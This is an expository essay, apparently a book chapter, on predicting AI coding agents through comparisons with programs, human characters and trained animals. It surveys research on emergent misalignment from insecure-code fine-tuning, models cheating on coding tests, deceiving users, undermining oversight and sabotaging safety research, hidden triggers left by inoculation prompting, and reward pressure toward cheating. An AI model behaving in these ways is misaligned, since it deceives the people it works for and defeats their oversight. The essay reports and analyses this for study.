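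The effect of answer probability persisted more clearly. On the cipher, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. McCoy and colleagues take both results as support for their approach, since OpenAI had trained o1 to reason as well as, presumably, to predict text. This is reasonable, but it makes the approach harder to refute, because a good score can be attributed to the training in reasoning and a bad score to the training in prediction.

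In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) found that the pull toward likely text affected models' reasoning. They used shift ciphers on nonsense words, so the right answer was always unlikely text. The reasoning model QwQ-32B often decoded a message, treated the result as a possible error because it was not English, and reached its length limit before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 also treated a correctly decoded message as a possible error.

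In a related study, a group at Google DeepMind altered well-known puzzles until they were trivial. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models that solved the originals tended to fail the easy versions, with errors that suggested they were recalling the original solution. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same sharp drop for the best of 11 models. Prompting the models to think in steps helped, but they still did worse on the altered puzzles.

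These scores are old for this field, so they are not a reliable guide to how a current agent would score. In a newer test on ciphers, *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 could not reliably decode an unknown cipher in an unknown language, but that task is much harder and the result is little evidence of how strongly agents favor the likely answer. The direction of the errors seems less likely to change than their number. If a company's financial year starts in February, it would be sensible to check whether the coding agent has moved the start to January without saying so.

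### Where the agent stops behaving like a program

Somebody wrote each rule in an ordinary program. When Stanford's medical centre gave hospital administrators early access to COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, staff protested against "the algorithm", and many people took this to mean machine learning. *The brain is a computer is a brain* (Baria and Cross, 2021) describes the algorithm as a fairly simple formula that a few people had designed. Someone could have read that formula, found the part that favoured administrators and changed it.

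Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a language model, but not enough to look up what an agent will do, as they could by reading an ordinary program's code. None of the model's billions of numbers is an instruction for handling faulty tests. Keller and Eisenmann point out that the hardware is well understood and the algorithm is a known series of matrix multiplications, yet people still fail to predict many of a model's abilities from its training goal, data and architecture.

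The agent also lacks a specification like a conventional program's. A payroll program comes with a description of what it should do, and any departure from that description is a bug. Developers of language models also write down how they want a model to behave, but they train it toward that description with examples and scores, and the resulting model may match the description in some situations and not in others. The description is good evidence of what the developer wanted but weaker evidence of what the agent will do.

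Repairing a model also differs from repairing a program. A programmer who finds a wrong tax rate changes only that number. A developer who finds that a model miscounts letters can train it further, but the training adjusts many numbers at once and need not produce the general skill. For example, the models that learned to answer the strawberry question still failed on a misspelling. Changing the instructions or the scaffold is quicker, but a user can't be sure how far the change will reach until she tries it. When Musawi and Lu gave GPT-4o fifty worked examples that covered every letter of the cipher, its accuracy barely changed.

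An agent also differs from an ordinary program in that it does not reliably separate commands from data. A spreadsheet does not treat the contents of a cell as a menu choice. A language model receives its instructions and its material as one stream of text, and either can affect how it handles the other. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a sentence about a decision and the political climate, it produced one about a "decryption" and a "programming language", apparently because the instructions had mentioned a cipher. The text of a web page or email may therefore affect what an agent does, even when its user meant the text only as material.

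GPT-4o was less reliable than a program when it answered shift cipher problems directly, and its answers were often wrong. It could still write a program for the cipher that always worked, as Musawi and Lu confirmed by running the code.

### Whether it does the same thing twice

An agent can give different outputs for the same input, which people don't expect of software. Its network computes the same probabilities each time, at least in principle, but the software around it usually picks the next token partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the output should repeat. McCoy and colleagues ran their tests at temperature zero, as did Uzan and Pinter.

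Musawi and Lu could not set the temperature when they tried DeepSeek-R1 on its developer's website in February 2025. They asked it five times to encode two nonsense words and got five different outputs, all wrong. If capitalization is ignored, there were only three different outputs, and each differed from the right answer by one wrong letter or one swapped pair. Five tries at one question are too few to show how often the model's mistakes vary but stay this similar.

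Variation matters more in an agent's work than in a single answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early difference can change the course of a long task. The files and web pages the agent uses may also have changed since the last run. The manager was right to ask for 100 tasks and a count, because she would have learned very little from one clean run.

Even at temperature zero, a small change in the input can have effects that would be surprising in a program. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly in 46% of cases when McCoy and colleagues wrote the numbers in digits, and in 17% when they wrote them as words in alternating capitals. It also did better at one arithmetic task when they added a sentence telling it to return an answer based on an input. A prediction that holds for one wording may therefore fail for another with the same meaning.

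### The computer as a brain

The comparison with a program needs examining even though the agent literally is one, because people who hear the word "program" base their expectations on the programs they know. Baria and Cross discuss a similar point about brains, which count as computers under an abstract mathematical definition. They reply that a gun is literally a hole-puncher, since it puts holes in things, but that it would be unwise to call it one when talking to people who need to punch holes in paper.

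Baria and Cross distinguish two directions of the metaphor between brains and computers. Neuroscientists describe the brain as a computer, for instance when they compare the retina to a camera's image sensor, and engineers describe the computer as a brain when they explain its storage as memory. Most metaphors work better in one direction than the other, but in this one the two directions have become mixed together. The word "computer" first meant a person who did calculations, and by the 1940s popular writers were calling computing machines giant brains.

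A person who thinks of the agent as a machine may still predict its behavior from human features suggested by the words used to describe it. If a product description says that an agent has "memory", a buyer may expect it to recall last month's complaint when a similar one arrives, as a colleague would, but the scaffold may only search saved notes for matching words. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra worried about the reverse effect. He complained in 1985 that people who talk about machines in human terms end up talking about people in mechanical ones, and that writers on computer-assisted learning had reduced education to something like the conditioning of Pavlov's dog. In 1984, Earl MacCormac warned that a metaphor is most dangerous when people forget it is one. If they say that both humans and computers have "beliefs", they may assume that both have them in the same way.

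### Autocomplete and the stochastic parrot

Two well-known phrases describe language models by their training task. "Autocomplete" likens a model to the phone feature that suggests the next word. Emily Bender and colleagues introduced "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper about the dangers of ever larger language models. Baria and Cross, also in 2021, cite that paper for the points that the models are fluent enough to give a false impression of understanding and that training them uses energy and damages the environment. Neither point is a forecast of which problems a model will solve.

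Other people predicted from the phrases that a model that only continues text or stitches together what it has seen will fail whenever a problem is really new. Mathematics is a good place to check this, because a proof is either right or wrong and experts know which problems are open. Keller and Eisenmann report that language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in one attempt. The model can't have copied the solution, because nobody had found one before.

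That refutes the forecast in its plain form. A defender could reply that the proof recombines steps from earlier mathematics. It may, but most human proofs do too. If "stitching together" covers a new proof of a famous problem, the phrase no longer predicts what a model can't do. The Quanta essay itself treats the science of AI reasoning as unsettled, and a correct proof does not settle whether the model understands it, but the forecast was only about what models can do.

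"It only predicts the next word" is too broad a description, because it fits any system that writes text one piece at a time, including one that writes only correct proofs. To predict the last line of a calculation reliably, a model has to do the calculation or something equivalent. Keller and Eisenmann similarly criticise arguments from the simplicity of the training goal, which they trace to misconceptions about optimisation and about what cognition requires. McCoy and colleagues also started from next-word prediction, but they made definite forecasts by specifying which text the model had learned to predict, working out which answers would be unlikely in that text, and naming the wrong answers that would appear instead.

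"Autocomplete" also leaves out post-training. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that networks trained on next-token prediction and then by reinforcement learning, or training by score, had an advantage over networks trained only on next-token prediction. They were tested on a small problem, deciding whether a string of 50 ones and zeros had an odd or even number of ones. A forecast based only on next-token prediction describes a system that hardly anyone now uses as an agent.

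Bender and colleagues' warning about fluency has held up better than the forecasts. Most of the models that Musawi and Lu tested failed the cipher almost completely, yet they still wrote chains of reasoning that looked correct. A manager who reads a clear, confident report from her coding agent still has to run the code, because the agent could write such a report even if the code didn't work.

### Libraries and markets

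Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are best seen as cultural and social technologies, like writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. This compares a model with systems that let people use information others have gathered, rather than with a single machine. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know without any of them explaining it, and a language model condenses a vast amount of human writing into a form that people can query.

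If we compare a model with a tool like the printing press, the interesting predictions are about society. We would expect disputes over who gets paid for the writing, as there were after printing was invented. We would also expect new institutions to form around the models, as editors and libraries did around books, and we might ask whether people who all consult the same few models will come to write and think more alike. People trying to decide whether a model is more like a person or a parrot will probably overlook these questions.

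Comparing the agent to a market or a library gives the manager little help. An economist can predict that a bad harvest will raise the price of wheat without knowing what any one trader will do, but the manager needs to predict what a single agent will do. Her agent also edits files, whereas a library only holds texts for people to read. The agent's training text contains both honest bug reports and clever ways of getting past a test, so knowing that the agent draws on all of it doesn't tell her which to expect. That depends on the agent's later training, instructions and scaffold, which can differ between two agents trained on much the same text.

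## Comparing the agent with a human

To predict how post-training will change an agent, people who compare agents with humans ask what sort of person would behave as the training examples show. They then expect the agent to act like that person in other situations too. This rule explains several results that surprised researchers, but it is much less useful for predicting what an agent can do.

### From many characters to one

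*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, gives the fullest version of this comparison. It starts from what a network has to learn to predict text. The researchers gave the pre-trained network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a story in which Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job. The network's continuation ended with David, who wanted the job himself, giving her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. It has to do the same for people arguing in a web forum and for robots in science fiction. Marks and colleagues call each character a network can simulate this way a persona.

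A developer can get a crude assistant from such a network without further training by giving it sample conversations between a user and a helpful assistant, adding a new question, and letting it write the assistant's reply. According to the persona selection model, post-training refines this character's traits, but the network is still writing lines for a character. Post-training can also add skills. For example, nobody in the pre-training text used Anthropic's format for calling tools, so the network has to learn that the Assistant knows that format.

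Users then deal mainly with the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of Hamlet, whose psychology people can discuss although he isn't real. The comparison with a human is therefore about the Assistant persona. A name such as "Claude" can also refer to four other things, and the comparison applies to those only as far as the persona governs what they do.

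Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is original. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described pre-trained language models as simulators, which can produce many characters without being any of them, and Jacob Andreas argued similarly that the models learn to represent the people behind a text. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described conversation with a chatbot as role play. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) traces the newer model to these three accounts and notes that it adds a strong link between the network before and after post-training. If post-training only selects and refines a character, the ingredients of that character should already be in the network before post-training, and researchers can look for them there.

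The source in this comparison is closer to a character in human writing than to a real person, and some of those characters are machines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the first half of a sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They find it very implausible that any part of Claude's training had rewarded that goal. Models also sometimes write as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors", and OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on a laptop of its own. Such remarks are poor evidence that the system resembles a human in any other way, since it learned to write from human text. They are a reason to predict the agent by asking how people would write a character in its position, which may differ from what a real person would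 do there.

### What sort of person would answer this way?

Marks and colleagues take a request x and the answer y that the developer rewards, and ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They predict that training on the pair will make the Assistant more like that sort of character, including in situations unrelated to x.

The rule has the form of Bayes' rule, with characters as the hypotheses:

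P(character | request, answer) is proportional to P(answer | request, character) × P(character).

Suppose users ask for ordinary code, and every training answer contains a security hole they didn't ask for.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of leaving such a hole in one answer | Probability after one example | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 97% | 1% | 49% | 2% |
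| Careless | 2% | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 30% | 80% |

The malicious character starts at 1% and reaches 80% after two examples, because it leaves holes so much more often than the others. If the users had asked for a security hole, perhaps for a class on computer security, all three characters might have supplied one 90% of the time, and the same code would have left the probabilities where they started.

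Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not support a strict reading, in which training is only this kind of updating. The calculation is a guide to the direction of a change and does not give a rate.

The rule fits some odd results. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to state that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Another group trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's responses.

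Developers can also apply the rule before they train. Suppose a company wants its agent to keep its instructions confidential. It could train the agent to say that it doesn't know them or to say that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the secret, but only a liar would give the first, so under the rule developers should expect training on that reply to make the agent more willing to lie about other things.

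### Training on bad code

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) produced the best-known result of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security holes. (Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples.) The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention that the code was insecure. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, including statements that it wanted to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

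Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked the copies 44 questions designed to bring out misaligned behaviour. Copies trained on wrong answers often recommended illegal or harmful acts. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly and listed robbing a bank first. Copies trained on correct answers did not recommend such acts.

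Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. The rule can explain this, since plausible bad advice suggests a deceiver, while a claim that people should never see a doctor suggests someone joking. The copies trained on obviously wrong answers did give more satirical replies.

Other groups have found very different rates. Several papers, including *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used a misaligned model for another purpose and also measured it.

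In that 2026 paper, training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a rate above 40% for a smaller model, OLMo 3 7B, though the rate varied widely between questions and was highest for those about safety and harm. But when *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat, only one became noticeably misaligned, at 18%. A forecaster with only the rule could not have predicted these differences.

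The effect also runs in the other direction. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes a model that had learned only to be helpful. Training it on examples from two narrow categories, harassment and illegal acts, made it behave better across a general set of safety categories, including some filtered out of the training data.

For the manager's coding agent, the closest experiments are those in which researchers trained models to cheat on programming tasks. Anthropic reports that a Claude model trained this way also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored zero on their test of broad misalignment, but it deceived people more and undermined oversight more. Both results could be explained by the training suggesting a dishonest character, but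 a forecaster couldn't use the rule to predict whether that character would be dishonest in minor ways or broadly malicious.

Critics object that the rule could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code never learned to write secure code and mean no harm. If Betley's model had stayed harmless, someone could have said that it had taken on the character of a decent but poorly trained programmer. If the careless coder in the table above left holes 60% of the time, as the malicious one does, the careless character would remain twice as probable as the malicious one no matter how many examples followed.

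Defenders reply that these training answers don't look like ordinary carelessness. By one estimate, about a sixth of them open files to every user of the machine for no reason, and the few lines each answer adds to the user's code always contain a security hole. That seems a fair reply for this data set, but it means that a forecaster has to read the training examples before applying the rule. The forecaster should also write the prediction down before seeing the result, because most of the evidence so far consists of results that people explained afterwards.

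### Asking for the bad behaviour

The best evidence for the rule is a control experiment in which researchers kept the same insecure answers but changed the users' requests to ask explicitly for insecure code. The resulting model did not become broadly misaligned. The rule predicts this difference between the two models, whereas anyone who predicted from the answers alone would have expected them to turn out alike.

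Developers use this in a method called inoculation prompting. If they expect some bad behaviour to appear in the training examples, they add an instruction that requests it, so that the behaviour no longer counts as evidence of a bad character. Marks and colleagues compare praising a child for bullying with praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

However, the method hides part of the problem. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. They behaved well by default, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. Even instructions to write insecure or secure code brought some of it back. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites later experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculation removed the misalignment on general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled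 the training examples.

The comparison with a school play does not predict this, because a child who has played a bully does not start bullying when someone mentions the theatre. The human comparison correctly predicted how the inoculated models would behave by default, but not what would trigger their bad behaviour. A manager whose agent had this kind of training should test it on coding tasks, because a friendly conversation could easily fail to reveal the problem.

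### Looking for characters inside the network

When a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for directions, which are patterns in which some of these numbers rise and others fall together. They can measure how strongly a direction is present, and they can steer the network by adding or subtracting the direction while it writes. If steering changes the network's behaviour, the direction plays some part in causing that behaviour.

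Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million simpler features. They compared the model before and after training on bad answers, picked 1,000 features that had become more active, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest of these is most active, in ordinary text, on speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed them. The feature became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model's answers still looked normal.

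In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models whose weights are public. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The persona selection model implies that the misaligned character comes from roughly this kind of text.

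Researchers can also start from a trait and look for its direction in a model's activations. Chen and colleagues introduced such directions, called persona vectors, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to compute them. Researchers use a description of a trait, such as "evil", to generate one group of answers that show the trait and another that don't. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. According to Marks and colleagues, instructing a model to show a trait and training it to do so shift its activations along the same vectors. One would expect this if training, like an instruction, selects among characters.

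### The Assistant's place among the characters

These studies concern bad characters, whereas *The Assistant Axis* (2026) concerns the ordinary Assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and generated 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and found the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultant and analyst, and the default Assistant lay close to the consultant and analyst end. They defined the Assistant axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activations and the average for the other roles.

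Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The researchers also took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer two pre-trained networks that had not been trained to be assistants. These networks then described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Much of the Assistant therefore seems to come from human characters in the pre-training text.

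Lu and colleagues also simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The further a model had moved, the more often it then answered a harmful question, although the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The role mattered too, since a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel at about the same distance from the Assistant.

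To prevent this drift, the researchers set a floor under the model's position on the axis. If h is the list of activations, v the axis and τ the floor, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far along the axis the activations lie. Above the floor, the last term is zero and nothing changes. Below it, the formula adds back exactly what is missing. This cut harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around the model's training by nearly 60%, without loss on four tests of ability.

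Such experiments show that networks contain directions that control character-like behaviour, and that many of these directions exist before post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can read emotional content as accurately from the activations of pre-trained networks as from those of post-trained ones. But post-training also adds something new. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can distinguish their own writing from that of humans and other models, whereas earlier work found no such ability in pre-trained ones.

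Emergent misalignment has other possible explanations besides the selection of a character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues for a persona account but also describes a rival account without personas, in which training that strengthens one feature also strengthens others close to it in the network. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training erodes the network's ability to tell characters apart. When models trained on harmful data filled in questionnaires in various roles, they chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers to the same question in the same role varied more. A person would expect a model playing a villain to be fairly consistent, but a model that mixes up its characters to be erratic. The persona selection model doesn't help to choose between these expectations because, as *Characterizing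 the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out, it does not predict how coherent the new character will be.

The rule has the most difficulty explaining a result in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The experimenters had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. If we ask what sort of person would write these numbers, the answer is almost anyone, so the rule predicts no change. Training can evidently alter a network in ways that don't depend on what a human reader would infer about a character from the examples.

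### Errors no person would make

Language models also make mistakes that hardly fit any character. Models that can solve advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Models have also miscounted letters, partly because they process text as tokens. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its hidden reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and called it correct. Some text that means nothing to a person can also change a model's behaviour.

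Marks and colleagues reply that these are faults of execution. Suppose a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have intended the mistake or may not have known better, but is writing a character either way. They argue that a network that miscounts letters is likewise still simulating a knowledgeable assistant, but lacks the knowledge to do it well. The persona selection model predicts human-like intentions, and the network's abilities limit how well the network can carry them out.

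If this reply can be used without restriction, the model becomes hard to refute, because human-like behaviour would count in its favour and all other behaviour would count as bad acting. A reasonable restriction is to accept an error as a fault of execution only if a separate test shows that the network lacks the ability. Letter counting meets this condition fairly well, because the errors also occur when nothing about the Assistant's character is at stake. The sum does not, since a network that can do advanced mathematics can add 3 and 5, and Haiku had just done so. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network had learned two conflicting things about the Assistant, that it knows arithmetic and that it answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about itself. That may be right, but it is an extra assumption, and nobody would have predicted the answer from it beforehand.

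The restriction also makes the model testable. Errors that come from lack of ability should become rarer as networks improve, so contradictions that persist in very capable networks would be evidence that something other than a character is producing the text.

When someone asks an assistant to repeat one word many times, the output can degenerate into text like that of the pre-training data. Marks and colleagues accept that in such cases the network is no longer producing text in the character of the Assistant. Strangely formatted text from an agent's scaffold could conceivably have the same effect, and asking what a sensible employee would do would not predict this.

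### Goals outside the character

If all of an agent's goals belong to the Assistant, the agent would rarely surprise someone who fully understood that character. Marks and colleagues leave open whether all the goals do belong to it, and describe a range of views that differ mainly in how much goal-directed behaviour comes from the network itself.

The masked shoggoth, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is at one end of a range of views about the network. On this view, the network has its own goals, possibly very strange ones, and plays the Assistant to achieve them. At the other end, the network is like an operating system or a simulation engine. It has no goals and runs the Assistant as the laws of physics "run" a person. In between, post-training may have created a router, a simple mechanism that selects which character appears.

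*Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, calls the shoggoth a perfect metaphor because nobody knows what a shoggoth is, so everyone can read their own opinion into it. The views are more useful once someone spells out what each would lead one to expect of the coding agent:

| View | What to expect at a faulty test | What to expect in a very unfamiliar situation |
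|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Whatever a character with the Assistant's traits would do | Behaviour that still fits some recognisable character |
| Router | A change of character whenever that used to raise the training score | Habits left over from training, which may no longer serve any purpose |
| Masked shoggoth | Honest work for as long as this serves the network's own goals | Possibly the skilled pursuit of a goal that no character would have |

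The router is easy to overlook. Suppose developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it could learn to switch, for that one subject, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The user gets a false impression either way, but in the second case no character is lying, so an investigator who searched the network for signs of lying might find none.

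Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model continued the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a pre-trained network might. A shoggoth with steady goals would presumably show some sign of them outside conversations, but Marks and colleagues usually see none.

The other observation is harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side of the coin that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other side 1% of the time. The preference held across 50 versions of the message, whereas the pre-trained network gave the two sides roughly equal odds. Claude was continuing the user's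 words, so if it merely predicted text, it should have given the two sides similar odds too. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters. Marks and colleagues conclude that their observations don't settle the matter.

The answer may also change as developers do more post-training. Networks that began with random numbers have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by training only on results, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require human characters. Post-training grew a great deal during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that their model predicted no worse at the end of the year, but they report no measurement. Some forecasters expect heavy training by score to distort the Assistant gradually until it resembles no character anyone has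 written about. If that happens, people could keep basing predictions on its name and manner of speaking long after these had stopped being a good guide.

### What one answer tells people about the next

Besides predicting an agent's dispositions, people use the human comparison to judge what it can do, often without noticing. If a new colleague explains a hard theorem, nobody checks whether she can do fractions, because people who can do the first can also do the second.

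Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this habit in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 judgements, across 79 tasks, of how people revise their beliefs about a respondent after seeing it get one question right or wrong. The revisions were regular enough for a language model to predict them. They then examined how well models would do on the questions that people would choose to give them. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones, because their good answers led people to trust them with further questions that the models got wrong.

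GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones would do better on those tasks, but people can still make the same mistaken inference about them. Models have since solved well-known puzzles but failed trivial versions of them, as the DeepMind study of altered puzzles found. A person who had seen only the successes would not have expected the failures. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its successes lead people to check it less, so the remaining mistakes may do more damage.

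Barak gives a reason to expect such uneven skills. Many abilities improved together in human evolution, but they need not do so in machines. He also notes that a language model, unlike a typical person, might answer "Zygote" when given a multiple-choice question with options A to D.

The comparison can also mislead people about how agents learn. Barak thinks human learning is a better metaphor for deep learning than statistics is. Children learn addition before algebra, so someone using the metaphor would expect a network to benefit greatly from curriculum learning, which means training on easy examples before hard ones. In 2023 he had not yet seen a convincing demonstration of this benefit, although choosing better training text seemed to help.

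Developers now order training coarsely. Some add a stage between pre-training and post-training, for instance to show the network stories about AI systems that behave well. This orders material by purpose, so it doesn't test whether easy examples should come first. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning and found no convincing case in which a schedule produced the same skill with better general behaviour.

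The order of training examples can still matter a great deal in fine-tuning, but not in the way a teacher would expect. After 6,000 examples of insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, and the misalignment almost vanished. Training it on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, though few people would expect a corrupted employee to reform after reading 120 good answers about health.

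### When the human comparison has predicted well

Comparing an agent with a human has been most useful for predicting the direction in which training or instructions will change its behaviour. The comparison works when the examples given to the agent clearly suggest one sort of person, as unrequested sabotage does, and when the forecaster knows what the user had asked for. It has been little help in predicting how often the behaviour will occur. Examples of the same kind of bad advice led one model to give misaligned answers 40% of the time and another almost never.

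The comparison also depends on people having written about similar situations. Pre-training text contains many employees who must choose between admitting a failure and covering it up, so one can reasonably expect a coding agent to respond to clear orders and to an easy way of reporting a problem, as GPT-5 did in *ImpossibleBench*. But the option to flag a task changed Claude Opus 4.1's behavior much less, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the comparison. For situations with few human precedents, such as working alongside a thousand copies of oneself, a forecaster who asks what a person would do is mostly guessing.

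In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the models stayed close to the Assistant during coding but moved away from it in emotional conversations. A forecast based on the Assistant's usual character should therefore be more accurate for a coding agent than for a companion app. And when a coding agent cheats on a test, it probably hasn't drifted into another character. The cheating may be part of the Assistant's own character, or it may come from something else that training by score built into the network. The manager can't tell which by imagining an employee, and it would be more useful to find out what the training rewarded.

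## Comparing the agent with an animal

People compare agents with animals in three ways. The first is to ask what an agent's training rewarded, which treats it a little like a trained animal and can help a manager predict its habits. The second is to test agents with experiments designed for animals, as some researchers do, and a manager can use these experiments to check her agent's abilities. The third comes from some writers on law and robotics, who use working animals, such as sheepdogs or oxen, as the model for a machine that acts partly on its own while a person is responsible for it. This last comparison is mostly useful for predicting how people will organise themselves around the agent.

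### From puzzle boxes to reinforcement learning

In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. A cat would scratch and push at everything until it happened to open the box. Over many trials it got out faster, and Thorndike concluded that animals tend to repeat whatever brought them satisfaction in the same situation. B. F. Skinner later built a chamber in which a lever released food and a machine recorded every press. He also developed shaping, in which the trainer rewards rough attempts at a behaviour, then gradually demands closer ones.

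Reinforcement learning applies this idea to machines. A program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who did much to found the field in the 1980s, drew directly on research into animal learning. When developers post-train a language model by scoring its attempts at tasks, each attempt is an action and its score is the reward.

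Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (*The Animal-AI Environment*, 2025) rebuilt Skinner's chamber inside a simulated arena, with a button that released a reward. PPO, a widely used learning method, never learned to press the button when the agent started at random places. The researchers then tried shaping, by starting the agent right in front of the button, where it would probably press it by accident, and moving the starting point back in stages. With shaping, PPO solved some arrangements, but overall it did not do significantly better than an agent that moved at random. Dreamer-v3, a newer method, learned with or without shaping and scored higher with it.

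An animal trainer would have expected shaping to help. The benefit of starting with easy examples is harder to show for networks that learn from text. This makes sense because a network that predicts text gets a correction at every word, while an agent that never touches the button gets no reward to learn from.

### What the reward leaves out

The main prediction from the trained animal is that an agent learns what its trainers rewarded, which may differ from what they meant. A simple case shows why. Suppose that a coding agent in training either works honestly or gets around the tests, and that it cheats with probability c. Let R_C be the average reward for cheating and R_H the average reward for honest work. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each round of training changes the agent's inclination to cheat (strictly, the logarithm of the odds) by an amount proportional to

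c × (1 − c) × (R_C − R_H).

This expression does not include the developers' intentions. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, and cheating always works. If honest work passes 90% of the time, the average reward for cheating is 0.1 higher. If honest work passes only 20% of the time, it is 0.8 higher, so the push toward cheating is eight times as strong. Similarly, a dog that gets a treat for every shoe it brings back may start taking shoes out of the cupboard.

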